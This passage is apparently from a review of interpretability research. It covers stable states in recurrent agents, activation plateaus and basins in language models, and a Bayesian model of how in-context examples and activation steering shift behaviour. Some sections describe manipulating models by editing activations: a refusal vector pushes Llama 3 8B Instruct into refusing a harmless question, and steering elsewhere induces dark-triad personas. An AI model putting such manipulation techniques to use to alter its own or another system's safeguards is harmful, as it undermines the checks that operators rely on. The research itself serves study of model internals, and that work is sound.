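Li, Wu and colleagues also tested a subspace by intervention, which is rare in this literature. They used canonical correlation analysis, a method that finds directions along which two sets of data vary together, to match the loops to the shapes of the agents' routes. The correlations stayed above 0.7 for ten pairs of directions. The experimenters then took the hidden state of an agent that had settled on a route in a maze and gave it to an agent at the start of an episode:

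| Hidden state at the start | Typical time to settle on the best route |
|---|---|
| Blank | about 250 steps |
| Copied from a settled loop | about 50 steps |
| Copied, with all but the best-matched directions randomised | about 50 steps |
| Copied, with only the best-matched directions randomised | about 250 steps |

The best-matched directions therefore carry the agent's knowledge of the route, and the rest of the hidden state contributes little. The experiment doesn't locate a boundary between two routes, which would require moving the hidden state from one loop to another in small steps. Such a boundary may not always exist, because similar routes had neighbouring loops, and Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent can adapt by moving smoothly among them. An agent that did so would not need to cross between basins.

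### Fixed points for decisions, oscillations for evidence

The way a network learns may affect which stable states it has. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) trained networks of 250 recurrent units on a decision task. A cue indicates which of two noisy signals is relevant, and after a delay the network must classify that signal as positive or negative. They trained some networks with rewards and others with the correct answers (supervised learning), stopping once a network reached 95% accuracy.

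The researchers then prolonged the signals until each network settled. Networks trained by supervised learning, from correct answers, almost always settled at a fixed point. Networks trained by reinforcement learning, from rewards, often settled into *quasi-periodic* oscillations, which never exactly repeat, especially when the signals were weak and the right answer was hard to tell. Starting training from a wider range of random weights made these oscillations much more common under reinforcement learning but had a negligible effect under supervised learning. The comparison covers only one algorithm of each kind and closely related tasks.

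At the final decision, the reward-trained networks have two fixed points, one for each answer. While the signals are on, the hidden state moves to a position that reflects their strength. It keeps this information through the delay and then falls into the basin of one of the two fixed points. Signals just on either side of zero can therefore lead to opposite, stable answers.

The oscillations are better supported than the geometric picture. Kononov and colleagues identified the oscillations from the equations for all the active units, so this finding doesn't depend on a projection. Their picture of a smooth surface for evidence and two separate points for decisions comes from an autoencoder, a network that compressed the 250 activations into three numbers. They trained it partly to make the first two numbers correlate with the strengths of the two signals, so some of the neat alignment in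 the picture results from that training.

Kononov and colleagues believe the oscillations help the network weigh ambiguous evidence, but they did not disrupt the oscillations to see whether decisions suffered. They acknowledge that the oscillations could be a by-product and propose this experiment to find out. Their interpretation calls for caution because the hidden state of one reinforcement-learning agent in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) fell into a cycle that held little information about the task. The cycle was about four steps long, in episodes of about 500 steps.

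### Hysteresis or delay

A slow response can look like hysteresis. *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents* (Pae, 2026) reports hysteresis in a small agent and proposes it as a measurable sign that a machine has something like a subjective perspective. The agent moves around a grid whose three zones differ in how noisy its observations are. It receives no reward and learns to make its observations predictable. It has a fast internal state and a slow "global" state of 12 numbers that influences its actions.

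After training, the agent spent nearly all its time in the quietest zone. Pae then swapped the noise levels of the quietest and noisiest zones every 40 steps and tracked the global state's projection onto the difference between its averages under the two arrangements. The projection rose gradually after each swap one way and fell gradually after each swap back. The randomness of the agent's choice of actions (its entropy) hardly differed between the two kinds of swap. Pae interprets this as hysteresis in the global state alongside a policy that mostly reacts to the present.

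A single stable state that moves slowly would produce the same curves. The design makes the global state slow by limiting how far it can move at each step and by penalising changes during training. The projection is also likely to rise after one kind of swap and fall after the other, because the chosen direction runs from one average to the other. In the one-unit example, a connection of 0.95 gives this kind of delay, whereas a connection of 2 gives hysteresis.

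To test whether the global state merely lags or has two stable states, Pae could approach an intermediate noise arrangement from each side and then hold the noise constant. The two runs will converge if the state merely lags, but they can stay apart indefinitely if it has two stable states. Pae leaves direct changes to the global state for future work, so the state's influence on behaviour is also untested. The measured entropy hardly depended on the direction of the swap, so the results give no evidence of a behavioural switch with different thresholds in each direction.

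### Foraging agents and the search for a threshold

Foraging requires an animal or agent to switch between behaviours. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents with 512 recurrent units to survive in a 96×96 grid world of which they see only a small part. Food patches run out and refill slowly, and predators roam nearby. In each new arena, the agent first makes widening loops around its starting point, then switches to travelling directly between food patches it has already found. Agents without recurrent memory did much worse.

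In agents that had also learned to report their own position, the researchers could use the hidden state to predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than a simple baseline could. Without that extra training, the predictions were no better than the baseline. The hidden state therefore contains information about where the agent will go, but this result doesn't explain what makes it stop exploring. The study did not look for a threshold or change the hidden state during an episode. The switch also may not be very sharp. In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) describe the second phase as "noisy revisitation", in which agents still explore, but less.

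Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues had already looked for a threshold in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022). They placed agents with 256 recurrent units in a simulated field with two patches. Each patch gave less reward the longer the agent stayed, and refilled when the agent entered the other one. On average the agents left after about 122 steps, and stayed roughly ten steps longer for each extra metre between the patches. The researchers asked whether activity inside the network builds up to a fixed level at which the agent leaves, as some theories of animal decisions propose.

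The researchers divided 3,790 visits by one agent into four groups, from the earliest departures to the latest. In one example unit, activity rose after the agent entered a patch, and it rose faster on visits that ended early. This held for 19 consecutive steps, but the relationship was weak. At step 20, the correlation between the slope and the departure group was −0.12, which accounts for about 1.4% of the variation, although a slope measured over a single step is bound to be noisy. The same pattern appeared in a principal component that captured 14% of the variation in the hidden state. The researchers chose this component in an exploratory search because it resembled recordings from monkeys.

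If the agent leaves when activity reaches a fixed threshold, the level at departure should be the same for early and late departures. This was nearly true for the example unit. Only the group with the latest departures differed from the others, and the test statistics imply that grouping by departure time explains less than 1% of the variation in the unit's level at departure. The principal component fits less well, since its level differed between almost all the groups and the grouping explains about 20% of the variation. The statistics do not support convergence for the component, although the curves in the study's plots appear to converge just before departure.

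When the patches were farther apart, activity rose further before the agent left, but not detectably more slowly. A threshold on this activity alone would therefore have to change with distance. The boundary may instead depend on at least two directions, one for the rising activity and another for the expected journey. A fixed boundary of this kind would look like a moving threshold if only the first direction were measured.

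Wispinski and colleagues caution that their results do not establish that the agent accumulates evidence in this way, and they did not intervene on the hidden state. A direct test would be to raise the example unit's activity in the middle of a visit. The agent should leave early if the unit helps trigger departure, and stay if the unit only reflects a decision made elsewhere in the network.

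## Plateaus and basins in language model activations

A transformer has no hidden state like a recurrent agent's, but every activation passes through dozens of layers before the output. If those layers draw nearby activations together, as successive time steps can in a recurrent network, the margin will stay almost constant while an activation moves within one region and change quickly at the region's edge. The delivery robot's margin, by contrast, changes evenly as it passes through zero.

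### Moving from one text to another

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) looked for such regions using pairs of sentences that differ only in the last word. For the small language model Qwen2-0.5B, the most likely next word after "The house at the end of the street was very" is "quiet", but it is "a" if "in" replaces "very". The researchers recorded the residual stream after the first layer at the last word of each sentence, giving activation A for the first sentence and B for the second. They then reran the first sentence with A replaced by A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final activation moved from its original value.

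As α increased, this distance stayed small, jumped, and then levelled off near its final value. It would have grown in proportion to α if the later layers responded evenly. The flat stretches are called *activation plateaus*. The margin between the two continuations, which is the difference between the scores of "quiet" and "a", followed much the same course. So in this case the margin itself changes abruptly, before the model chooses the highest-scoring word.

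Between sentences with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output instead changed at a nearly constant rate, which Janiak and colleagues interpret as movement within a single region. In larger Qwen2 models, however, the curves for similar and dissimilar pairs looked more alike. The researchers suspect that more capable models make distinct predictions even for near-synonyms. If so, the difference in meaning needed to cross a region's edge depends on the model.

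Plateaus develop during training. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, the curves were almost straight in models with random weights. The curves grew steeper as training progressed, and were steeper in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 7 billion parameters. The regions are also big. Along a path that seemed to cross only one edge, hundreds or thousands of the on/off gates in the model's last layer changed sign, so an edge does not simply mark where a single unit turns on.

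### Plateaus as error correction

Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) had reported the effect two months earlier, in a forum post on GPT-2, an older and smaller model. They were testing a prediction about *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only roughly perpendicular. Each active feature then produces a faint signal along the directions of many others. If a network computes with such features, this interference should build up from layer to layer unless something suppresses it. A network that suppresses small disturbances should also suppress small changes an experimenter makes to its activations.

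Heimersheim took GPT-2 activations from real text and rotated them towards random directions without changing their length. The model's output probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. When he started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output began to change immediately. He cautioned that this may only show that GPT-2 behaves oddly on inputs unlike any it has received. He also found that an activation left its plateau sooner when he rotated it towards another real activation than towards a random one. He later wrote that he was less confident in this result, because follow-up work suggested that the choice of baseline might explain much of the difference.

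A random vector is a poor imitation of a real activation. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built better imitations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation down into a small number of active features drawn from a large learned dictionary. Their most careful imitations matched real activations in how common the active features were and in the angles between them. These worked almost as well as real activations when used as targets. When the researchers moved a real activation towards one, the output jumped after about 43 steps on average, compared with 41 for a real target and 52 for a random one. But the imitations had weaker plateaus than real activations when used as starting points, so matching these feature statistics is not enough to put an activation on a full plateau.

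### How layers build a plateau

Each transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward network then processes each token's vector separately. In 2025, researchers traced plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the feedforward networks. The plateaus hardly changed when the researchers held the output of every attention part fixed while moving the activation, but they disappeared when the feedforward outputs were held fixed instead. Each layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the edge between them a little more. The effect depended most on the number of layers between where the researchers changed the activation and where they measured the result.

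The one-unit network from the previous section shows how small effects can compound in this way. If each layer replaces a number *x* with tanh(2*x*), then after five layers 0.5 and 0.9 both become about 0.957, differing by less than 0.001. Over the same five layers, 0.1 becomes 0.94 and −0.1 becomes −0.94, so their difference grows from 0.2 to 1.87. Real layers differ from one another and act on thousands of dimensions, but the GPT-2 experiments suggest that they also compress differences inside regions and stretch them between regions. In those experiments, the feedforward parts were most sensitive to their input where the output jumped.

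A second kind of correction is easy to confuse with this one. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had just written. When the researchers scaled up one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, which shows that the next layer was responding directly to it. The next layer cancelled the contribution almost exactly along some directions but increased it by about half along others.

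GPT-2 showed no such pattern, but Heimersheim and Mendel first saw plateaus in that model, so plateaus can form without the pattern. The two may still work together in models that have both, and both may help explain why steering often takes a strong push. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a steering vector has to exceed what the next layer can cancel. The work on plateaus suggests that the vector has to move the activation past the edge of a plateau.

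### The shape of an edge

If plateaus exist to protect features from interference, a smaller push should be enough to leave the plateau when it follows a single feature's direction than when it is spread over several features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in six models in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They estimated directions for concepts such as wealth, gender and various languages from the difference in average activations between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated activations from ordinary text towards each of two concepts and towards mixtures of them, and recorded the angle at which the output had changed by a set amount.

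Let *x* and *y* be the parts of a push that lie along the two directions, and let *x*₀ and *y*₀ be the pushes that break the plateau along each direction alone. The researchers fitted the edge with the curve

(x/x₀)^p + (y/y₀)^p = 1.

When *p* is 2, the edge is an ellipse, and after rescaling only the total size of the push matters. As *p* grows, the curve approaches a rectangle, in which each direction has its own threshold and a push along one does not help to cross the other's.

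For pairs of concept directions, the median *p* in Gemma-2-9B was 2.30. Directions found by two automatic methods gave 2.16 and 2.19, while random directions and other controls gave between 1.97 and 2.02. The result for concept directions held in all six models, and *p* fell steadily towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the concepts. (Janiak and colleagues had mentioned Gemma as an exception to their findings on plateaus. Nobody has explained the discrepancy.)

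The effect is consistent but small. If two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture of them has to be pushed 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as either one alone. This is about 5% further when *p* is 2.3, compared with 41% further if the thresholds were fully independent. The true *p* may be higher, because the estimated directions are imperfect. In a small artificial network whose features are known, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured *p* between 3 and 3.4 along the true features, and between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions moderately misaligned with them. However, when they made preliminary attempts to discover features by searching for a high *p*, they found directions that did not otherwise behave like features.

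They also acknowledge another possible cause of plateaus. Real activations may lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and the layers may return stray points to that surface. Even if the error-correction account is right, it does not make the whole edge of a plateau low-dimensional, because a network with more features than dimensions would have a very large number of protected directions. The low-dimensional claim requires that the edge between two particular behaviours involve only a few of these directions.

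### Circles through activation space

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped the regions more fully and connected them to behaviour. The study, from the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities, covers Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Language models still produce coherent text after fairly crude edits to their activations. To explain this, the paper proposes that the layers themselves return disturbed activations to regions that produce sensible output.

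The researchers moved activations around circles rather than along straight lines, because a straight line eventually leads to unusually long vectors, which these models handle differently. For an activation *x* and a perpendicular direction *u* of length one, the circle is

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (û sin θ + x̂ cos θ),

where ‖*x*‖ is the length of *x*, and *û* and *x̂* are unit vectors along *u* and *x*. At θ = 0 the circle passes through *x*, and at 180° it reaches the opposite point, −*x*. The researchers sent every point of the circle through one or more layers and measured the *speed* of the output, meaning how far it moves for each small step in θ. Low speed means that the layers keep neighbouring points close together, and high speed means that they pull them apart. A stretch of low speed between two peaks is what the study calls a basin.

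The researchers compare speeds along a path, so a basin is a region that the layers stretch less than its surroundings. Points inside it need not converge, although the word "basin" may imply that they do.

To test whether basins are specific to real text, the researchers compared activations from web pages and other documents with two kinds of imitation. "Gaussian" imitations were random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and "shuffled" imitations took each coordinate from a different real activation. Speed along a circle through a single activation did not distinguish real activations from imitations, since both sat in a basin with peaks in speed roughly 90° to either side.

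The difference appeared when the circle passed through two activations and the researchers followed it through several layers. Speed usually peaked between two real activations, forming a barrier that put them in separate basins, while two imitations generally shared one basin. The researchers tested whether the height of the barrier could distinguish 128 new pairs of real activations from pairs of imitations. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen imitation pair (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation).

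| Model | Real pairs against Gaussian imitations | Real pairs against shuffled imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.963 | 0.980 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 0.986 |

These figures show that barriers regularly occur between unrelated real activations, but not that each barrier separates two behaviours, because the pairs came from random places in random documents. Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complicated pattern for very similar activations, such as those for the same word in slightly different contexts.

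Changes in vector length provided separate evidence of correction. Real activations grew moderately from layer to layer, while imitations often shrank, which requires a layer to add a vector that points against the one it receives. At each model's best layer, the change in length alone distinguished real activations from Gaussian imitations with an AUROC of at least 0.965, although it did much worse at the last layers. As the imitations passed through more layers, their growth approached that of real activations. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the layers were moving the imitations into more natural regions.

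### Moving a model into the refusal basin

The study's first behavioural test used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones. Earlier research had found that adding a particular vector to the activations makes such models refuse harmless requests. Finlayson and colleagues computed such a vector from harmful and harmless requests, and mapped the activation space along it at each token of the model's answers.

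When the model explained why the sky is blue, its activations lay in one basin, and at many tokens there was a second, shallower basin in the direction of refusal. When it refused to say how to poison someone, many of the maps were reversed, with the activations in the deeper basin on the refusal side. The researchers then asked about the sky again and moved only the activation at the first token of the answer to the lowest-speed point of the refusal basin. The model refused, and its activations mostly stayed on the refusal side at later tokens.

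This comes close to demonstrating that crossing an edge causes a behavioural switch, but it is a single illustrated case. The study reports no success rate over many questions and no comparison with a push that stops just short of the barrier. That comparison would matter because a strong enough push along this vector might cause a refusal whether or not there is a basin at the far end, and this push was stronger than the one ordinary refusal steering applies at every token.

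### Separate basins for separate languages

Language is easier to measure, since one character often identifies the script. The researchers averaged Llama's activations at layer 16 over Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese and Greek, and used the differences between the averages as directions. In the plane spanned by the English-to-Chinese and English-to-Greek directions, they found three basins, one for each language. The layout was similar around all six activations they show, two per language, and each activation lay in its own language's basin. English, the main language of the model's training data, had by far the largest basin.

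This is closer to a low-dimensional boundary than the barriers between random pairs are, because the same two directions separate the languages around different activations. When the researchers moved activations along the English-to-Chinese direction, the model's most likely next token also changed with the basin, from English in one to Chinese in the other.

If steering works by carrying activations into another basin, a fixed strength will move activations too little for some tokens and too far for others. Finlayson and colleagues therefore chose the strength separately for each token. Their method measures the speed along the English-to-Chinese direction and moves the activation to the deepest minimum on the Chinese side, up to a maximum strength. If the only other basin lies in the opposite direction, which often means the output is already Chinese, the method leaves the activation unchanged.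 If it finds no second basin, which happens in under 0.5% of cases, it uses a fixed strength.

They compared this with the plain difference between the two averages, with a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 activations, and with an "oracle" that uses the result to find the best strength for each token. The tests used 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia, which also supplied the tuning data, and 10,000 from other web pages. The table shows how often the most likely next token was in the wrong or the right script. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

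| Steering strength | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, other pages | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.16% | 18.74% | 59.23% | 58.61% |
| Tuned, fixed | 11.18% | 8.18% | 68.07% | 74.81% |
| Set by the basin | 10.55% | 6.61% | 69.10% | 77.94% |
| Oracle | 4.43% | 3.92% | 79.13% | 82.36% |

Aiming for the basin beat the tuned strength on every measure. On the other web pages, it cut non-Chinese output from 8.18% to 6.61%, closing 37% of the gap to the oracle. On Wikipedia it closed only 9%. Most of the improvement over the untuned vector came from choosing a sensible fixed strength. Aiming for the basin added a smaller gain, which was greater on unfamiliar text.

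The result supports the claim that the speed along a direction shows where the model's output changes, since the method uses nothing else to choose a strength. It is weaker evidence that the lowest-speed point of a basin is the best place to aim, because any method that adjusts the strength token by token has an advantage over a fixed one, and the comparison includes no other method that does this. A simple alternative would give every token the same final projection onto the English-to-Chinese direction, equal to the Chinese average. If that worked just as well, the position of the boundary would matter but the basin around the target would not.

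### Basins across layers, not across time

These basins, unlike the stable states of recurrent agents, act only within one pass through the layers, since the computation for the next token starts again at the first layer. A basin can absorb a small disturbance during that pass, but it cannot by itself keep a model refusing, or writing Chinese, for a whole answer. In the refusal example, later tokens may have stayed on the refusal side because attention gave them access to the edited token, or because the answer so far already read like a refusal. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

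An informal forum experiment on Gemma 3 27B gives weak evidence on this point. The experimenter replaced an activation at layer 40 with blends of activations from two prompts and read the next 30 tokens. When the prompts were "The capital of France is" and a request to describe a cat in a living room, the first six of eleven blends produced one text and the other five produced another. But the text also changed twice between two geography prompts that the experimenter had placed in the same cluster, so a change of text does not reliably mark a border between clusters. The repeated outputs also suggest that the model always chose its most likely token, which alone would make the text change in steps. The experimenter then started from blends near a change and followed the activations over 40 generated tokens, but the activations did not approach the centre of any cluster. This is consistent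 with basins that act only across layers, but the clusters came from 207 prompts and may not correspond to the basins that Finlayson and colleagues mapped.

The four models in the Finlayson study have about 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest systems, and Janiak and colleagues observed steepening with size only up to 7 billion. Some of the Finlayson experiments, including the one that matched basins to scripts, also removed the context, leaving only the tested token and a start-of-text marker. Removing the context isolates the feedforward parts, and the measurements of vector length were similar when it was restored. In ordinary use, however, a model's activations depend heavily on the preceding text, and attention could move them towards a barrier or move the barrier itself.

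## How context and steering add up to a sudden change

A prompt can change a language model's behaviour without anyone editing its activations. When a prompt begins with a series of questions answered in an unusual way, the model tends to answer the next question in the same way, which is called in-context learning. The first few examples often make almost no difference. The next few produce most of the change, and any after that add little. Steering tends to produce a similar S-shaped curve as its strength increases. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, proposed that both curves come from a single sum. The sum changes smoothly, but converting it into a probability makes the behaviour seem to change suddenly.

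### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

The proposal treats a language model as if it were weighing two hypotheses, that it should show a target behaviour and that it should not. Its "belief" in the target is the probability that it gives an answer in keeping with that behaviour. Dividing this probability by the probability of the alternative gives the *odds*. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading some examples equal the odds beforehand (the *prior odds*) multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the target hypothesis predicts the examples than the alternative does. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

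log odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio.

Suppose that all *N* examples in the prompt show the target behaviour. If each were worth the same amount of evidence, the likelihood term would grow in proportion to *N*. Earlier measurements had found diminishing returns, so Bigelow and colleagues let the *n*th example contribute A·n^(−α), where α is between 0 and 1. The contributions of *N* examples add up to roughly A·N^(1−α)/(1−α), or γ·N^(1−α) for short. (In this section α is this exponent, and *m* is the steering strength.)

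For steering, they assume that a weighted sum of the activations gives the log odds. Adding *m* times a steering vector to the activations then changes the log odds by *m* times a constant, *a*, whatever the prompt contains. Because the change doesn't depend on the examples, it has the same effect as different prior odds. With *b* for the log prior odds of the unsteered model, the whole formula is

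log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α),

and the probability of the target behaviour is

probability = 1/(1 + exp(−log odds)).

The two behaviours tie when the log odds are zero. Solving for *N* gives the transition point, the number of examples at which the target behaviour becomes the more likely one:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

This applies when a·m + b is negative. Otherwise the model already favours the target behaviour without any examples. (One equation in the paper has the opposite sign. Here, positive log odds always favour the target.)

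When the model chooses between two tokens, such as "Yes" and "No", the log odds are the difference between their scores, which is the margin. The formula therefore describes how the margin depends on *m* and *N*, which the experimenter controls, and the boundary is a curve in the plane of these two quantities. The plane has two dimensions because the experimenter varies two quantities, so we can't infer from that alone how many directions of activation space are involved.

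### A worked example

If b = −16, γ = 4, α = 0.5 and a = 8, the log odds are 8m − 16 + 4√N. Without steering, the transition point is (16/4)² = 16 examples. Steering with m = 1 halves the amount that the examples must add to the log odds, from 16 to 8, so the transition comes at (8/4)² = 4 examples. Steering with m = −1 raises that amount to 24 and delays the transition to (24/4)² = 36 examples.

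| Examples | Log odds, unsteered | Probability, m = −1 | Probability, unsteered | Probability, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −16 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 1 | −12 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −8 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 9 | −4 | below 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 0 | below 0.001 | 0.50 | above 0.999 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |
| 36 | 8 | 0.50 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
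| 49 | 12 | 0.98 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

The log odds rise by 4 in every row, but nearly all the change in probability occurs within two rows. The first example adds 4 to the log odds and raises the unsteered probability by about six in a million. The sixteenth adds only about 0.5 and raises it from 0.38 to 0.50. The sixteenth example changes the probability far more, with an eighth of the evidence, because the model is already close to the boundary.

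The same holds for steering. At 16 examples, moving *m* from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.98. With no examples in the prompt, the same change leaves it below one in 100,000. An experimenter who tested the vector only on short prompts might conclude that it does nothing, even though setting *m* = 1 cuts the number of examples needed from 16 to 4.

The formula is continuous, although Bigelow and colleagues describe the two sides of the boundary as distinct phases. The curve is steep in the middle, but no single example moves the unsteered probability by more than about 12 percentage points. An abrupt step appears only if the model always gives its most likely answer. The plateaus and barriers in the previous section produce sharp changes differently, because the margin itself jumps there.

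### Tests on personas and relabelled sentences

The main tests used five personas that the models would not normally adopt. Three were the "dark triad" of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the others were moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, the language model was given 1,000 statements and had to answer whether it would say each one. "Yes" matched the persona for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a general shift towards one word could not be mistaken for adopting the persona.

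The researchers put between 0 and 128 persona-consistent answers in the prompt and steered one layer at a range of strengths. For each combination they averaged the probability of the matching answer over 100 random sequences of examples. They fitted the formula's four constants separately for every persona and language model. Each time, they left out a few neighbouring steering strengths and used the fitted formula to predict the results at those strengths.

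| Language model | Correlation with hidden results | Correlation for predicted transition points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, also gave 0.98, although it adopted the personas after only a few examples. The formula did less well, at 0.87, on traits that the models already tended to express, such as an interest in science.

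In a test without personas, the language model labelled sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples in the prompt swapped the labels' meanings, and the model had to adopt the new ones. Learning the swapped meanings took many more examples than adopting a persona did, and the correlation was 0.96. The steering vector ran from the ordinary labelling to the swapped one, so the underlying choice was still between two alternatives.

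The correlations of 0.98 are less demanding than they sound because much of the tested range lies on one of the two plateaus, where the probability is close to 0 or 1 and easy to predict. The transition points are a better test, though a correlation would stay high even if every prediction were too large by the same factor. The hidden strengths mostly lay between strengths used in the fit, and the constants came from the same persona and model. The results therefore show that a few measurements can predict the rest for one behaviour in one model, but not that anyone could predict the transition for a new behaviour or from short prompts alone.

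### Averages and single answers

Bigelow and colleagues report that the formula fits averages better than raw results. The fit to the averages can't show whether the model changes abruptly or gradually within each sequence of examples. If the model flipped completely at a different point in each sequence, and those points were spread between 9 and 25 examples, the average over many sequences would still be a smooth S-shaped curve.

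Steering can have a similar effect. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calibrated steering so that answers scored 30 out of 100 on average, and found that individual answers tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed. When answers split this way, the average reflects a mix of the two outcomes, and few answers score near 30.

### When steering is too strong or has no effect

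The formula implies that enough steering will always produce the target behaviour. In practice, very strong steering made the probability of a persona-matching answer fall back to 0.5, even after long runs of examples. The strength at which this began differed between personas. Bigelow and colleagues limited their main analysis to the 29 of 33 tested strengths over which the behaviour kept changing in one direction, so the high correlations don't cover the strengths at which the formula fails.

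Taimeskhanov and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why strong steering breaks down. Transformers rescale the residual stream before computing their final scores. As the steering vector grows, it outweighs everything else in the stream, so after rescaling only its direction is left and the scores no longer depend on the prompt. That would explain the return to 0.5 in the persona tests, because a model that ignored the question would match the persona on half of the statements whichever answer it preferred.

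They also proved that, in a simplified language model, the average probability of the words belonging to a target concept follows an S-shaped curve as steering gets stronger. The probabilities of most individual words instead rise, peak and then fall, as a few words that fit the concept most strongly take over. An experimenter who tracks one word can therefore see a behaviour appear and vanish while the concept's average probability is still rising.

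In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how the margin changes as steering approaches the breakdown. They compared the log probabilities of matched answers, one expressing a concept and one not, in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The difference grew linearly under weak steering, as the belief model requires, then levelled off. The total probability of the two sensible answers was highest near zero steering and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. Scaling up small changes to the weights produced the same pattern. To explain it, Xu and colleagues assume that activations normally stay in a limited region and that later layers handle them less reliably as steering pushes them out. Their equation fits the curves well, but they do not derive the region from the network.

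Steering can also fail at ordinary strengths. It had no clear effect on the small model phi-4-mini, and in the other models it usually worked at only one or a few layers. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that phi-4-mini may represent the personas in a way that adding a single vector can't influence, that their method may have found a poor vector, or that the model may not represent the personas at all. Setting *a* to zero makes the formula fit this result, but the formula can't predict which models will respond to steering.

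Some responses do not fit an S-shape. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the expression of most traits rose and then fell as steering increased, while the answers steadily lost coherence. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found that moderate steering towards eager tool use worsened performance, and stronger steering produced a new, stable pattern of behaviour.

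### Measuring the curve more closely

Most steering experiments compare a few strengths. *CBMAS* (Ismail, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) varied the strength in small steps in GPT-2 Small and recorded the margin directly. The model had to choose between a reassuring reply, marked A, and an unsupportive one, marked B. The margin for A rose smoothly with the strength and passed through zero at what the researchers call a tipping point, while random and perpendicular vectors left it almost flat. The belief model predicts this pattern. However, the steering vector was the difference between activations after choosing A and after choosing B, and the reassuring reply was always A. The vector may therefore have pushed the model towards the letter as much as towards reassurance.

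Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, measured 468 such curves in seven language models by steering activations from a short time horizon towards a long one. A logistic curve, the same S-shape as in the probability formula, fitted almost perfectly. Steering later layers gave much steeper curves, and Gupta and Shenk call the deep layers a near-step-function switch. For prompts that named a time scale, the rise from 10% to 90% took about 41% of the steering range in the first quarter of the layers and about 13% in the last quarter.

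The near-perfect fit is weaker evidence than it looks because the measurements come from a probe on the final layer, not from what the model wrote. The probe itself uses an S-shaped function, so it produces a logistic curve whenever steering moves the final activations at an even rate, whether or not the model's behaviour changes.

A steering curve measured in chat may not apply when the model acts as an agent and uses tools. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) measured curves for the same behaviour in both settings and compared their midpoints, the strengths at which steering has half its full effect. Of the five models whose curves Pinto considered reliable, three needed less steering as agents. Gemma-3-12B, for example, needed 62% of the strength it needed in chat. Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear difference. Llama-3.1-8B needed more, with a midpoint of 5.9 as an agent and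 4.8 in chat, but this difference was no longer clear in a stricter analysis. The fitted upper plateaus were almost the same in both settings.

The belief model may explain these shifts simply, because in it a setting that already favours a behaviour lowers the steering strength needed to produce that behaviour. The strength needed is −(b + γ·N^(1−α))/a, the point where the log odds are zero. In the worked example, it is 2 with no examples, 1 with four and 0 with sixteen. If the setting had no other effect, the agent's curve would be the chat curve moved sideways. Pinto's curves were closer to this than to a vertical rescaling, but in three of the five comparisons tested, the shift was larger at one end of the curve than at the other, so the effects of the setting and the steering do not add up exactly.

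These shifts also make it misleading to compare the agent with chat at a single steering strength. In all five comparisons, steering had a larger effect in the agent at some strengths and in chat at others.

### Whether the sum is a belief

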